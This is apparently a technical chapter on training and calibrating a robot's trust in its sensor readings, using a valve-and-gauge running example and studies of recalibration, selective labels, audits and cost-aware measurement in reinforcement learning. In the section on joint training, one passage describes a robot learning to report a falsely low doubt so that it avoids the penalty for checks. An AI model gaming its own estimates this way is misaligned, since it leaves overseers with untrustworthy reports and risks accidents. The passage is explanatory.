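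Readings from the same episode are rarely independent. Suppose an engineer has 20 episodes of 50 steps each, and the needle was stuck throughout one episode, so 50 of the 1,000 readings (5%) are false. Treating the readings as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. That interval is too narrow, because the engineer has seen only one fault in 20 episodes.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole episodes. The engineer draws 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the measure. The engineer repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which runs from 0% to 15% in this example. The same procedure works for the Brier score, the ECE or the robot's average cost.

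Calibration also depends on which readings the robot takes. Suppose a head assigns 95% trust both to dials in a dry hall, which are correct 99% of the time, and to dials near a steam line, which are correct 91% of the time. If the robot reads both equally often, the head is calibrated. If a new policy sends it to the steam line nine times in ten, the fraction correct at 95% trust falls to about 92%, although neither the head nor the dials have changed.

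Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured a similar effect on recordings from a physical robot arm. They used a fixed model that predicts what the camera will show after each movement, and calculated an error limit that 90% of its predictions should stay within. They then drew the calibration data mostly from small movements and the test data mostly from large ones. As this shift grew stronger, the share of predictions within the limit fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

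The remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that the new policy meets more often. At the strongest shift, exact weights restored the share to 91.0%, and weights learned from data to 90.9%. Weighting reduced precision, because 500 weighted examples carried only as much information as 73 unweighted ones. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at five, the share fell back to 83.8%.

The experiment concerns the size of prediction errors, but the same weighting could apply to a set of checked gauge readings. The weighting works only if the old policy sometimes visited the steam line and the gauges there are still as accurate as they were then. If a gauge has drifted, the engineer needs new checks. Later trials with language-model agents show that reinforcement learning can also change the head, so one calibration test before training isn't enough.

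### What a calibration error costs

The table shows what the robot in the gauge example loses by acting on a wrong doubt, given the same costs as before and a perfect check.

| Stated doubt | True doubt | Gap | Robot's choice and cost | Best choice and cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.025 | Open, 3 | Check, 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Check, 1.05 | Open, 0.5 | 0.55 |
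| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Check, 7 | Check, 7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.1 | Fall back, 10 | Check, 9.5 | 0.5 |

The robot loses 1.7 per step when a gap of 0.025 leads it to open a valve it should have checked. It loses nothing from a gap eight times as large if both doubts lie between the thresholds, because it checks either way. The reliability term of the Brier score ranks these two errors in the wrong order, giving 0.000625 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

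*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses *calibration fixed decision loss* to mean the payoff lost by trusting a miscalibrated predictor in one particular decision. The *calibration decision loss* is the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. A low ECE limits the loss, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as only a loose upper bound. In the gauge example, the costs of the three choices change with q at rates that differ by at most 100, so the loss from a gap of 0.2 is at most 20, and the actual loss in the table is zero.

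An engineer should therefore test calibration near the thresholds, and here the lower one matters most. One test is to check all the readings on which the robot would have opened the valve without checking, and compare the number of false ones with the sum of the stated doubts. If 1,000 such readings have an average doubt of 0.005, about five should be false. Thirty would mean the robot was losing 1.7 per reading. The engineer should repeat the test on readings just above the threshold, where doubts that are too high lead to unnecessary checks. If an accident could cost anywhere from 50 to 1,000, the lower threshold could be anywhere from 0.025 down to 0.001, and the tests need to cover that whole range.

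Rossellini and colleagues generalize this idea as the *cutoff calibration error*, which measures calibration over intervals of estimates instead of at single values. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated from a finite sample, and it still limits the loss in decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only monotone corrections, which never reverse the order of the estimates. It therefore doesn't cover the correction needed for a head that gives 0.91 to its best readings and 0.99 to its worst, since that correction must reverse their order.

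### Correcting the estimate

If the errors are systematic, the engineer can correct them without retraining the head. *Recalibration* uses readings held out from training to fit a function that converts raw trust estimates into better ones. Testing the result requires another set of readings.

*Platt scaling*, named after John Platt, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

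Here s is the raw score. If s is the logarithm of the odds that the reading is correct, setting a = 0.5 and b = 0 would replace those odds with their square root. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a stated trust of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The overconfident robot, whose readings were right 90% of the time, now has a doubt of 0.09 instead of 0.01, so it checks.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that readings with higher raw trust are at least as likely to be correct, and fits the best non-decreasing step function. Suppose four equally large groups with raw trust 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 50%, 80%, 60% and 90% of the time. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a trust of 0.7. It can follow shapes that Platt's curve cannot, but it needs more data. It is also dangerous when errors are rare, because if the readings with the highest raw trust all happen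 to be correct in the calibration set, their new trust is exactly 1. The robot would then never check such a reading, however bad an accident might be.

An engineer can also leave the estimates alone and move the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that this removes the same loss, provided the true probability rises with the estimated one. In the Platt example, the robot would keep its raw doubts and check whenever they exceeded about 0.00013. Neither method can separate the steam-line dials from the dry ones if the head gives both the same score, or improve a head that always reports 0.98.

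*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* tested both forms of recalibration on its verifier's trust score, the fraction of a model's checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out items, of which 81% were correct, the raw score was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.088, and the Brier score fell from 0.121 to 0.111. A constant trust of 0.81 would have had an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.154, so even the raw score was more informative. With 484 items, the standard error of the overall fraction correct is already about 0.018, so the difference between 0.060 and 0.088 is weak evidence of which method would do better elsewhere.

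Better calibration did not lead to better decisions in that study. In a rerun on physical constants, the system used the recalibrated score as a gate to avoid regenerating answers that were already correct. The gate blocked no regenerations. Each answer contained only one checkable claim, so the score was either 0 or 1 and repeated the verifier's verdict. The system did spoil fewer correct answers, but this was because the researchers had corrected an outdated reference value.

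### Calibrated predictions in reinforcement learning

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to bring recalibration into reinforcement learning. It deals with agents that plan using a learned model of how their actions affect the world. After each round of experience, the method splits the data in two, trains the model on one part and fits a recalibration function on the other. The agent then plans with the corrected predictions.

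On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method needed half as many samples as the previous leading approach. In a simulation based on sales data from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, an agent ordered perishable goods and was penalized equally for waste and unmet demand. Recalibration raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2% of the goods shipped but cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8%. The total penalty fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. On synthetic choice problems where the original model's assumptions held, recalibration made no significant difference.

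Malik and colleagues argued that it is much better for predictions to be calibrated than *sharp*, meaning close to 0 or 1. They proved that a calibrated model gives the right expected value for any function of the outcome, averaged over the situations in the data. But a model that predicted the same average outcome for every action could also do this, and it would not help an agent choose between actions. They conceded that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

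*Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses calibration to choose between correcting a simulator and learning a model directly from scarce real data. The method keeps separate data for fitting, selection and calibration, and deploys the kind of model with the lower calibration risk. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the chosen model earned about 1,530 more reward than the rejected one, with an interval from 427 to 2,833. In two other comparisons, the difference in reward was too uncertain to show which model was better.

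Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found a case in which calibrated predictions did not improve safety. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with fixed and moving obstacles, using four world models, all well calibrated. Safe planners often penalize actions whose predicted results are uncertain. Here that penalty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34% because it steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not always safe. A small network trained on past collisions reduced the rate to 14%, and a penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%.

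The model's uncertainty about the robot's next position had a correlation of only 0.11 with how close the robot was to an obstacle. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of the world and a small change in position can cause a crash. The valve is a similar setting, so the trust estimate has to concern the safety limit as well as the gauge's accuracy.

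## Training the trust estimate

To train a trust head, an engineer defines what counts as a false observation, collects labelled readings, chooses the head's inputs and fits the head to the labels. The engineer then recalibrates the head on separate readings and tests it on kinds of fault absent from training. Labelling is the main difficulty, because a working robot seldom finds out whether a reading was correct.

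### Defining a false observation

The definition of a false reading has to fit the decision. The valve decision depends only on which side of the safety limit the pressure is on. If the engineer instead labelled every reading more than 1% off as false, a gauge that always reads 2% too high would get a trust estimate near zero, and the robot would keep checking or falling back even when the pressure is far below the limit.

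The definition may need to change with the action. If the robot also uses the gauge to record gas consumption, an error of 2% matters, so that task needs its own estimate. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) uses separate estimates to decide how much computation a language model should use on a problem. The controller can accept the current answer, return a more conservative one such as a majority vote, or generate more attempts. These options correspond to opening the valve, falling back and checking, although trust here refers to the model's answer rather than an observation. Each option has its own small head, which predicts whether choosing it will lead to a correct answer.

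The controller's score was its share of correct answers minus a penalty for computation. Giving each head its own weights raised the score from 0.710 to 0.714 on maths problems and from 0.662 to 0.668 on reasoning problems where the model revises a draft. These gains are about as large as the margin of error in another comparison from the same study, so they are only weak evidence for separate weights.

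### Where the labels come from

In a simulator, the engineer can make a pressure gauge's needle stick or blur the camera while the program records the true pressure. The program can then label every reading without risk, including those the robot would have trusted. But the engineer also chooses how often faults occur. If 20% of the simulated readings are false and only 2% of the real ones are, the head will greatly overestimate the probability that a real reading is false. When the two sets are otherwise alike, the engineer can correct this by multiplying the estimated odds that a reading is false by (0.02/0.98)/(0.2/0.8), or about 0.08. An estimated probability of 0.5 then becomes about 0.075. No such correction exists for faults that the engineer didn't think to simulate.

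Checks in the real plant cover the faults that actually happen there, but a check can be wrong. Suppose 0.5% of readings are false and the second gauge gives the right verdict 90% of the time. It will contradict 0.995 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9, or 10.4%, of the readings. A head fitted to these verdicts would learn an average doubt of about 0.10 instead of 0.005. An engineer who knows the gauge's reliability r can recover the true rate:

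$$q = \frac{q_{\text{observed}}-(1-r)}{2r-1} = \frac{0.104-0.1}{0.8} = 0.005$$

When errors are rare, a small mistake about the second gauge's accuracy can make the correction unusable. If the gauge is right 91% of the time and the engineer assumes 90%, the formula can give an impossible error rate of −0.7%. A check that is good enough to guide a decision may therefore be too unreliable to provide training labels. Liang and Kawaguchi tested the effect of bad labels by corrupting some of the labels used to fit and calibrate their heads. The maths score fell from 0.715 with clean labels to 0.709 with 10% corruption and 0.689 with 30%.

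Later consequences take no extra work to collect, but they often don't show whether a reading was correct. Suppose only one false reading in ten leads to an accident when the robot opens the valve. If 5% of readings are false, accidents follow only 0.5% of readings. A head that treated every uneventful opening as a correct reading would learn to estimate the chance of a false reading at 0.5% instead of 5%.

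Consequences make better labels when the agent can compare them with a specific prediction. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes a method for training robots partly on sequences of events generated by a learned simulator, and for estimating how far to trust those sequences. The method stores what happened after each recorded action, replays the same action in the simulator and measures the difference. These measurements train a second network to estimate the error of simulated sequences that have no real counterpart. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.067 on 1,500 such sequences and 0.074 on the 900 that ran furthest into the future.

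Disagreement between sensors is another signal that is easy to obtain. If two gauges are each wrong 2% of the time, independently, they disagree on 3.9% of readings, and each is equally likely to be wrong. When they agree, the doubt falls to about 0.0004. But if half of each gauge's errors come from dirt in a shared pipe, the doubt after agreement is about 0.01, 25 times higher. Disagreement therefore works better as an input to the head than as a label.

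*Learning to Trust Experience* estimates, without labels, how much to trust the rewards and other experience from which the agent learns. Every 1,000 steps, the method sorts recent experience into two clusters according to how steadily the agent's policy responds to it. Trust in an experience is the probability that it belongs to the cluster with steadier responses. This probability determines how much the agent learns from that experience.

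On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 30% of rewards replaced at random, this raised the average return from 805 to 854. The method's five runs varied too widely for that difference to be strong evidence of an improvement, although its worst-case return also rose, from 383 to 634. The gain was much larger, from 1,054 to 1,914, when the corruption occurred only in certain states.

These tests measured returns, not whether experience given 90% trust was reliable 90% of the time. Steady learning is also a doubtful sign that rewards are correct, because consistently wrong rewards can produce it too. In another test, the rewards had the wrong sign for the first 30% of training. Trust started low and recovered once the rewards were correct, but learning is often unsteady early on even with correct rewards, so the wrong sign may not explain the low trust. The mirror-world proof by Everitt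 and colleagues implies that if the sign had stayed wrong throughout, the agent could not have detected the error from its experience alone.

### Readings that nobody checks

A robot that follows the decision rule checks doubtful readings but not trusted ones, so it gets labels mainly for the readings it already doubts. This problem is called *selective labels*.

Suppose the robot takes 10,000 readings in a month. It checks 1,000 doubtful ones and finds that 200 are false. It trusts the other 9,000, of which 0.5%, or 45, are false. Most of the 45 cause no accident, so the robot never learns that they were false. A head refitted to the checked readings is trained on a sample in which 20% are false, although only 2.45% of the whole month's readings are. If a trusted gauge then sticks, the robot keeps trusting it and collects no evidence that the gauge is wrong.

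The usual remedy is a *random audit*, in which the robot checks a random sample of the readings it trusts. Auditing 2% of them takes 180 checks and finds about one error. The engineer then weights each checked reading by 1 divided by the probability that the robot would check it. The robot always checks doubtful readings, so each has a weight of 1. An audited reading has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, because it represents itself and 49 similar readings that the robot didn't check.

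| Group | Readings | False | Checked | Expected errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Trusted | 9,000 | 45 | 180 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |

The weighted errors add up to 245, which is the true total. The same weights go into the training loss. With the Brier score as the loss and e<sub>i</sub> as the probability that the robot checks reading i, the head minimizes

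$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{(p_i-y_i)^2}{e_i}$$

where N counts all the readings, checked or not. On average, this equals the loss the engineer would have calculated with a label for every reading.

In any one month, however, the result may be far from the average. There is a 41% chance that the audit finds no errors, and the head then learns that trusted readings are never false. If the audit finds two, the weighted count is 100 instead of 45. Capping the weights would reduce these swings but bring back some of the bias, as it did in Mittal and Gupta's experiment with the robot arm.

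An audit of 180 readings with no errors also can't show that the error rate is below the threshold of 1.1%, because that takes about 270 readings without an error. At the true rate of 0.5%, the robot would need about 1,000 audited readings to show this, or between five and six months of audits at 180 readings a month.

At the prices used so far and a doubt of 0.005, checking first costs 0.55 more than opening the valve without checking. All 180 audits therefore cost 99, compared with an expected cost of 4,500 from the 45 false readings. If a trusted gauge sticks so that every reading is false, auditing 2% of readings reveals the fault after 50 readings on average. A fault that makes only one reading in ten false takes 500 readings on average to detect.

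The engineer can learn more from the same 180 checks by auditing the more doubtful readings at a higher rate. Suppose 1,500 of the trusted readings have doubts just below the threshold and 2% of them are false, while only 0.2% of the other 7,500 are. Ninety audits in each group would find about two errors, compared with about one if all trusted readings were audited at the same rate. The standard error of the estimated number of false trusted readings would also fall, from 47 to 42. Putting nearly all the audits into the smaller group would find even more errors but would make the estimate for the whole plant less precise.

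The weights are valid only if the robot records the probability of a check when it decides whether to check. Every group of readings must also have some chance of being checked, because otherwise no labelled reading could represent that group.

Liang and Kawaguchi avoid selective labels by running every option on their training problems, including those the controller would not choose. They estimate that the controller's savings make up for the extra computation after 3,000 to 20,000 uses. At the plant, the equivalent would be for a crew to spend a week checking every gauge the robot reads.

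### What the head needs to see

A photograph of a stuck needle looks the same as one of a working needle, so the robot can't detect this fault from the current observation alone. Past readings help because a working needle usually moves a little, so forty identical readings in a row are suspicious. The robot's prediction errors can help too. If the robot has just started a pump and expects the pressure to rise, a needle that stays still is evidence of a fault.

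Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use prediction error to reject faulty sensor data, so trust refers to the observation itself. Their agents drive simulated cars and robots with the help of a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. At each step the world model forms an expectation p(z | h) of its next internal state z from the history h. It then forms a revised distribution q(z | h, x) after it receives the sensor data x. *Surprise* is the size of the revision, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

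$$\text{surprise} = \text{KL}\big[\,q(z \mid h, x)\;\|\;p(z \mid h)\,\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the data change nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. An agent with several sensors looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. Missing data would also cause surprise, so the researchers randomly switched sensors off during training.

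In one method, an agent with a single camera measures how badly its model reconstructs each image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries a cleaned-up image. If that image also fails the test, the agent ignores the camera and relies on its own predictions. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under every type of noise tested, including glare and jitter. But it only accepts or rejects an image, and doesn't give a probability that the agent could use to decide whether a check is worthwhile.

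Surprise can also be lower for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) present LucidWM, a world model that outputs a measure of doubt about its own predictions. They trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room. The table gives the probability that each measure is higher for a random image of the new room than for a random familiar image. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

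| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Surprise | Error of the predicted image | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 | not available |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so its images were easy to predict, and it scored as more familiar on most of the standard measures than the places the agent knew. But glare and jitter change how an image looks, which is probably why surprise worked for Zollicoffer and colleagues.

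A stuck needle is more like the new room than like glare, because its image looks ordinary. A rule that keeps the least surprising sensors could even select the stuck gauge over a working one that shows an unexpected rise in pressure. Prediction error is still a useful input, but the head should learn from labelled readings whether it raises or lowers the trust estimate, and by how much.

The agent's own certainty can't replace labels either. In a second experiment, *Learning to Trust Experience* trained a classifier with 3s labelled as 8s and 5s labelled as 6s for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. Its uncertainty fell quickly while it was learning from the wrong labels.

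### Training the head with the policy or separately

In joint training, the trust head and the policy share the early layers of one network, and the training loss is a weighted sum of their losses. This lets the head use what the policy has learned about the plant and adapt as the policy reaches new states.

The reward may bias the estimate. A robot that loses 1 unit of reward for every check can avoid this penalty by stating a doubt below 0.011. If the true doubt is 0.02, it avoids the penalty every time and has an accident only once in 50 readings, so training would reward the false estimate for long stretches. The engineer can prevent this by training the head only on the labels. Policy training still changes the shared layers, however, which can shift the head's estimates.

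LucidWM builds its doubt into the part of the world model that makes the predictions. The model describes its next internal state by a set of variables, each with K possible values. A standard model mixes a fixed 1% of uniform probability into each prediction so that it never rules anything out. Wen and colleagues replace that 1% with a doubt that depends on the situation:

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

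The doubt about a prediction is u = W / (S + W), where S is the amount of evidence the network outputs for the prediction and W is a constant, usually 2. With S = 198 the doubt is 0.01, and with S = 2 it is 0.5. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence towards zero everywhere, so it stays high only for combinations of situation and action that the agent has experienced. The method needs no labels and no additional network. But u measures how little experience supports a prediction, and the training does not make it equal to the frequency of errors. In one run, the doubt about the next step roughly halved as the model learned, while the prediction error fell by a factor of nearly 25.

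Separate training makes calibration easier to control. Liang and Kawaguchi fit their heads on one set of problems, recalibrate them on a second and test them on a third. On the maths problems, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error of the three heads from 0.061, 0.066 and 0.084 to 0.024, 0.029 and 0.041. Both before and after recalibration, the error was largest for the option of making more attempts, whose success depends on later decisions. Changing the language model, its evaluator or the prompts requires fitting and calibrating the heads again.

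An engineer can also alternate between training the trust estimate and training the policy. The method in *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* updates its error predictor after each change to the simulator and then freezes it while the policy trains, so the policy cannot alter the scores that select its own training data. *Learning to Trust Experience* reports that very frequent updates made trust follow short-term noise, while very rare ones made it slow to respond when the reliability of the rewards changed.

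*Uncertainty-Aware Perception for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Vath's thesis at Ruhr University Bochum, shows how an agent can use an estimate from a separate system, in this case an object detector. Vath calibrated the detector's confidence scores, so trust refers to what the detector recognizes in an image. In a simulated grid world, a single correction for all object classes helped little, but a separate correction for each class reduced the ECE without making detection worse. The robot could similarly use one correction for dials near the steam line and another for dials in the dry hall.

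Vath then gave calibrated scores to a reinforcement-learning agent in a 3D environment as an additional input. Its success rate was 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the baseline agent. The agent learned to check obstacles that had low confidence scores by approaching them to find out what they were. To show that calibration itself caused the improvement, the experiment would need a third agent that receives uncalibrated scores.

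### Testing on faults that training left out

Splitting the readings at random makes the test too easy, because images of the same stuck needle end up in both the training set and the test set. The engineer should instead leave one whole kind of fault out of training, and repeat this for each kind. For example, the engineer could train the head on noise and drift and keep stuck needles for the test. The engineer should report calibration separately for each kind of fault, since an average could hide one that the head misses completely.

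Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM on maps changed after training. Their agent turns away from its course, a move they call a *veto*, when its doubt stays above an alarm level for three images in a row. They set this level using only familiar images. On a map with a newly opened room, all 127 vetoes occurred inside that room, and on a map with a repainted dead end, 16 of 18 occurred inside the dead end. In one comparison with the same network and random seed, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps with vetoes and 362 without them.

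The count of vetoes shows that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't measure how often the agent missed a change. In a separate test, the alarm sounded on 25 of 29 walks into the new room. The camera images were accurate throughout, but the agent's expectations were out of date. A robot that used this kind of doubt as its trust estimate would check correct readings in every new building, and it could trust a gauge with a stuck needle if the building was familiar.

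No test can cover every fault, so the head's estimates should also be more cautious where data are scarce. Liang and Kawaguchi group similar situations and subtract a penalty from an option's score where the head made large errors on the calibration data. On the maths problems, this reduced computation from 58.6% to 54.7% of the maximum and barely changed the score. The equivalent for a trust head would be to raise the doubt in such situations, which would lead to more checks. The penalty depends on errors seen during calibration, so it doesn't protect against a new fault that resembles none of them.

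### Tracking a source's reliability

An agent can also estimate reliability without a trained head, by treating it as part of the hidden state in a POMDP. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, apply this idea to an adviser who suggests actions. Trust refers to the adviser, not to a single observation. The probability that the adviser suggests action σ in state s is proportional to

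$$e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}$$

where Q is the long-run value of the action and λ is the adviser's quality. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser with λ = 0 suggests each of them a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5 the adviser almost always suggests the best action. The agent considers five possible values of λ, from 0 to 10, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every suggestion, together with its belief about the rest of the world.

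One test used RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), an agent that ignored the suggestions scored 21.6. An agent that made no allowance for bad advice scored 12.4, and one that wrongly assumed λ = 5 scored 15.0. The agent that tracked the adviser's quality scored 23.6, the same as an agent that knew λ from the start. With a good adviser (λ = 5), the tracking agent scored 27.8 and the agent that knew λ scored 27.9.

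The same method could track a gauge. Suppose a working gauge gives a false reading 0.2% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time, and the robot starts with a 1% probability that the gauge is faulty. Its doubt about the next reading is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.007, so it opens the valve without checking. If an audit then finds one false reading, the probability that the gauge is faulty rises to 72%, and the doubt about the next reading rises to 0.36. A trained head would react this quickly only if its inputs included the results of past checks and its training data included examples of how those results relate to later false readings.

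Tracking also helps with selective labels. Asmar and Kochenderfer let the adviser's quality change at random, so without new suggestions the agent gradually becomes less certain of it. In the gauge example, if a sound gauge becomes faulty with probability 0.0001 at each reading, the robot's doubt rises between checks and crosses the threshold of 0.011 about 90 readings after the last successful check. The robot therefore tests a trusted gauge from time to time without a separate audit.

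These advantages depend on a correct model. The engineer has to specify the possible types of gauge, how often each gives a false reading and how often a gauge changes from one type to another. If real gauges fail more often than the model assumes, the robot will wait too long between checks, and the engineer would still need random audits to discover the mistake. The tracker in this example also ignores the camera image, so it cannot tell a clear dial from one covered in steam. A trained head can learn that difference, and it can also take the tracker's estimate as an input.

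## Learning a policy that decides step by step whether to check

The thresholds for checking compare the price of a check with what it saves on a single action. But in the plant, one check can protect many later actions, so the robot has to weigh the price against the total savings. Usually nobody can tell the robot in advance how large those savings will be, so it has to learn from experience when to check.

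### Checks whose value lasts

Suppose the robot's doubt about a gauge is 0.005, with the same values as before (L = 100, F = 10 and c = 1) and a perfect check. For a single valve, the check is not worth making.

Now suppose that ten valves depend on the same gauge and that a faulty gauge stays faulty throughout. Opening all ten without a check has an expected cost of 5. Checking once costs 1, and with probability 0.005 the robot then has to fall back ten times at a total cost of 100, which adds 0.5 and brings the expected cost to 1.5.

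| Valves left that depend on the gauge | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with one check now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.50 |

With n valves left, checking is better than opening them all when q exceeds c/(n(L − F)). The lower threshold falls from 0.011 for one valve to 0.0011 for ten. A doubt of 0.005 justifies a check at the start of a ten-valve round but not when only two valves are left, so a policy based only on the doubt will get one of these choices wrong.

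These figures assume that the robot keeps opening valves after a false reading causes harm. If the first accident always revealed the fault, the robot would lose 100 once and then fall back nine times. The expected loss from acting without a check would be 0.005 × 190, or 0.95, and the check would not be worthwhile. If only one false reading in ten led to an accident, and each accident caused a loss of 1,000, the fault would often stay hidden longer. The expected loss from acting without a check would then be about 3.4.

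A check also loses value over time because a sound gauge can fail later. Suppose a gauge fails with probability h = 0.0001 at each reading, all its later readings are false, and a technician replaces it as soon as a check exposes the fault. A robot that checks every n readings pays c/n per reading for its checks. A fault goes unnoticed for about n/2 readings, which adds hnL/2 per reading. The sum is smallest when

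$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}} \approx 14$$

and the cost is then about 0.14 per reading. A robot that followed the one-step rule would wait about 110 readings, until its doubt reached 0.011, and would lose about 0.56 per reading.

### Pairing each action with a measurement

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, set out the learning problem a year before the Cartpole experiment described earlier. At each step t, the agent chooses a task action a<sub>t</sub> and decides whether to measure the state that results (m<sub>t</sub>). It tries to maximize the *costed return*, which is the expected total reward minus the cost of measurements:

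$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)-C(m_t)\big)\right]$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. C equals c if the agent measures and 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm, AMRL-Q, keeps a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the long-run return of each pair of choices in each state. It also counts how often each action has led to each next state. When the agent measures, it sees the next state and updates the counts. When it doesn't, it draws a likely next state from the counts and carries on as if it were there. Pairs that include measuring start with a small bonus so that the agent measures often at first.

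Frozen Lake is a grid with holes to avoid. In a version where every move goes as intended, AMRL-Q averaged 18.5 steps and 10.5 measurements per episode. Ordinary Q-learning took only 14.0 steps but measured after every one, so it made more measurements than AMRL-Q.

*Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) identifies a flaw in this method. The table has a single entry for each square, whether the agent has measured its position or only guessed it, so measuring doesn't change the estimated future reward and only subtracts c. The agent stops measuring once the starting bonus has worn off, and in the paper's tests it made no measurements, whatever the value of c. A robot would stop checking for the same reason if its value estimates ignored its uncertainty.

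### Learning a model first

In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021) studied a setting where the agent either pays to see the exact state or sees nothing. They call this an *action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP*, or ACNO-MDP. Observing does not change the state, so what the agent learns about an action while observing still holds when it acts without observing.

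Nam and colleagues' Observe-then-Plan algorithm pays for an observation at every step of an initial period to estimate the transitions and rewards. A POMDP planner then uses these estimates to decide when further observations are worth their cost. Nam and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of episodes the algorithm needs before its policy is nearly optimal. The bound grows with S⁵A²H⁵/ε³, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in return.

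The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated patient with sepsis, who can be in 720 states. With S = 720, S⁵ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the guarantee is of little practical use. They allowed 1,000 episodes for the initial period. At each of five steps, the agent chose a combination of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation, and decided whether to accept a penalty for a full set of measurements. The table gives the average return after 2,000 episodes.

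| Method | Observation cost 0.1 | Observation cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-then-Plan | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| Planner that learns its model as it goes | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| Recurrent network | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Observing at every step | 0.492 | 0.638 |

A policy that merely kept the patient alive and in hospital would score 0.693, and only Observe-then-Plan did better. But during the first 1,000 episodes, it scored lower than the two methods that from the start chose when to observe. Nam and colleagues warn that so much exploration may be impractical or unethical with real patients. The same would apply to a robot that had to open valves at random to learn what they do.

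### Choosing the action before the measurement

Planning with every possible combination of actions and measurements becomes expensive as the number of states grows. Krale and colleagues simplify it with a heuristic they call *act-then-measure*. The agent first picks its task action as if it were going to know the exact state from the next step on. It then decides whether to measure by calculating the *measuring value*:

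$$\text{MV}(b,a) = -c+\gamma\sum_s b'(s)\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a_b)\Big]$$

Here b′ is the agent's belief about where action a will lead, and a<sub>b</sub> is the next action that is best on average under that belief. The term in brackets is what the agent would gain by knowing that the state is s. The agent measures the state if the result is zero or more.

This is the value of information again, calculated from long-run values instead of the losses from one action. Without a check, the robot in the ten-valve example would open the valves. It would do the same if it knew the gauge was sound, but knowing that the gauge was faulty would reduce its loss from 1,000 to 100. Without discounting, the measuring value is −1 + 0.005 × 900 = 3.5, the difference between the losses of 5 and 1.5 in the first table.

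Krale and colleagues proved that, when the agent knows the model, the act-then-measure heuristic loses at most the cost of measuring at every step, which is c/(1 − γ) over an unlimited future. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 20. Their proof starts from a policy that measures at every step and takes the best action for the state it sees. No policy could do better if measurements were free. When each measurement costs c, this policy therefore loses at most the total cost of its measurements, and act-then-measure does at least as well.

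The heuristic can lose the full amount. Suppose a robot can take a short route past dials covered in steam or a very slightly longer route past clear ones. It chooses the short route because it assumes it will always know the readings, and then it has to pay for a check at every dial.

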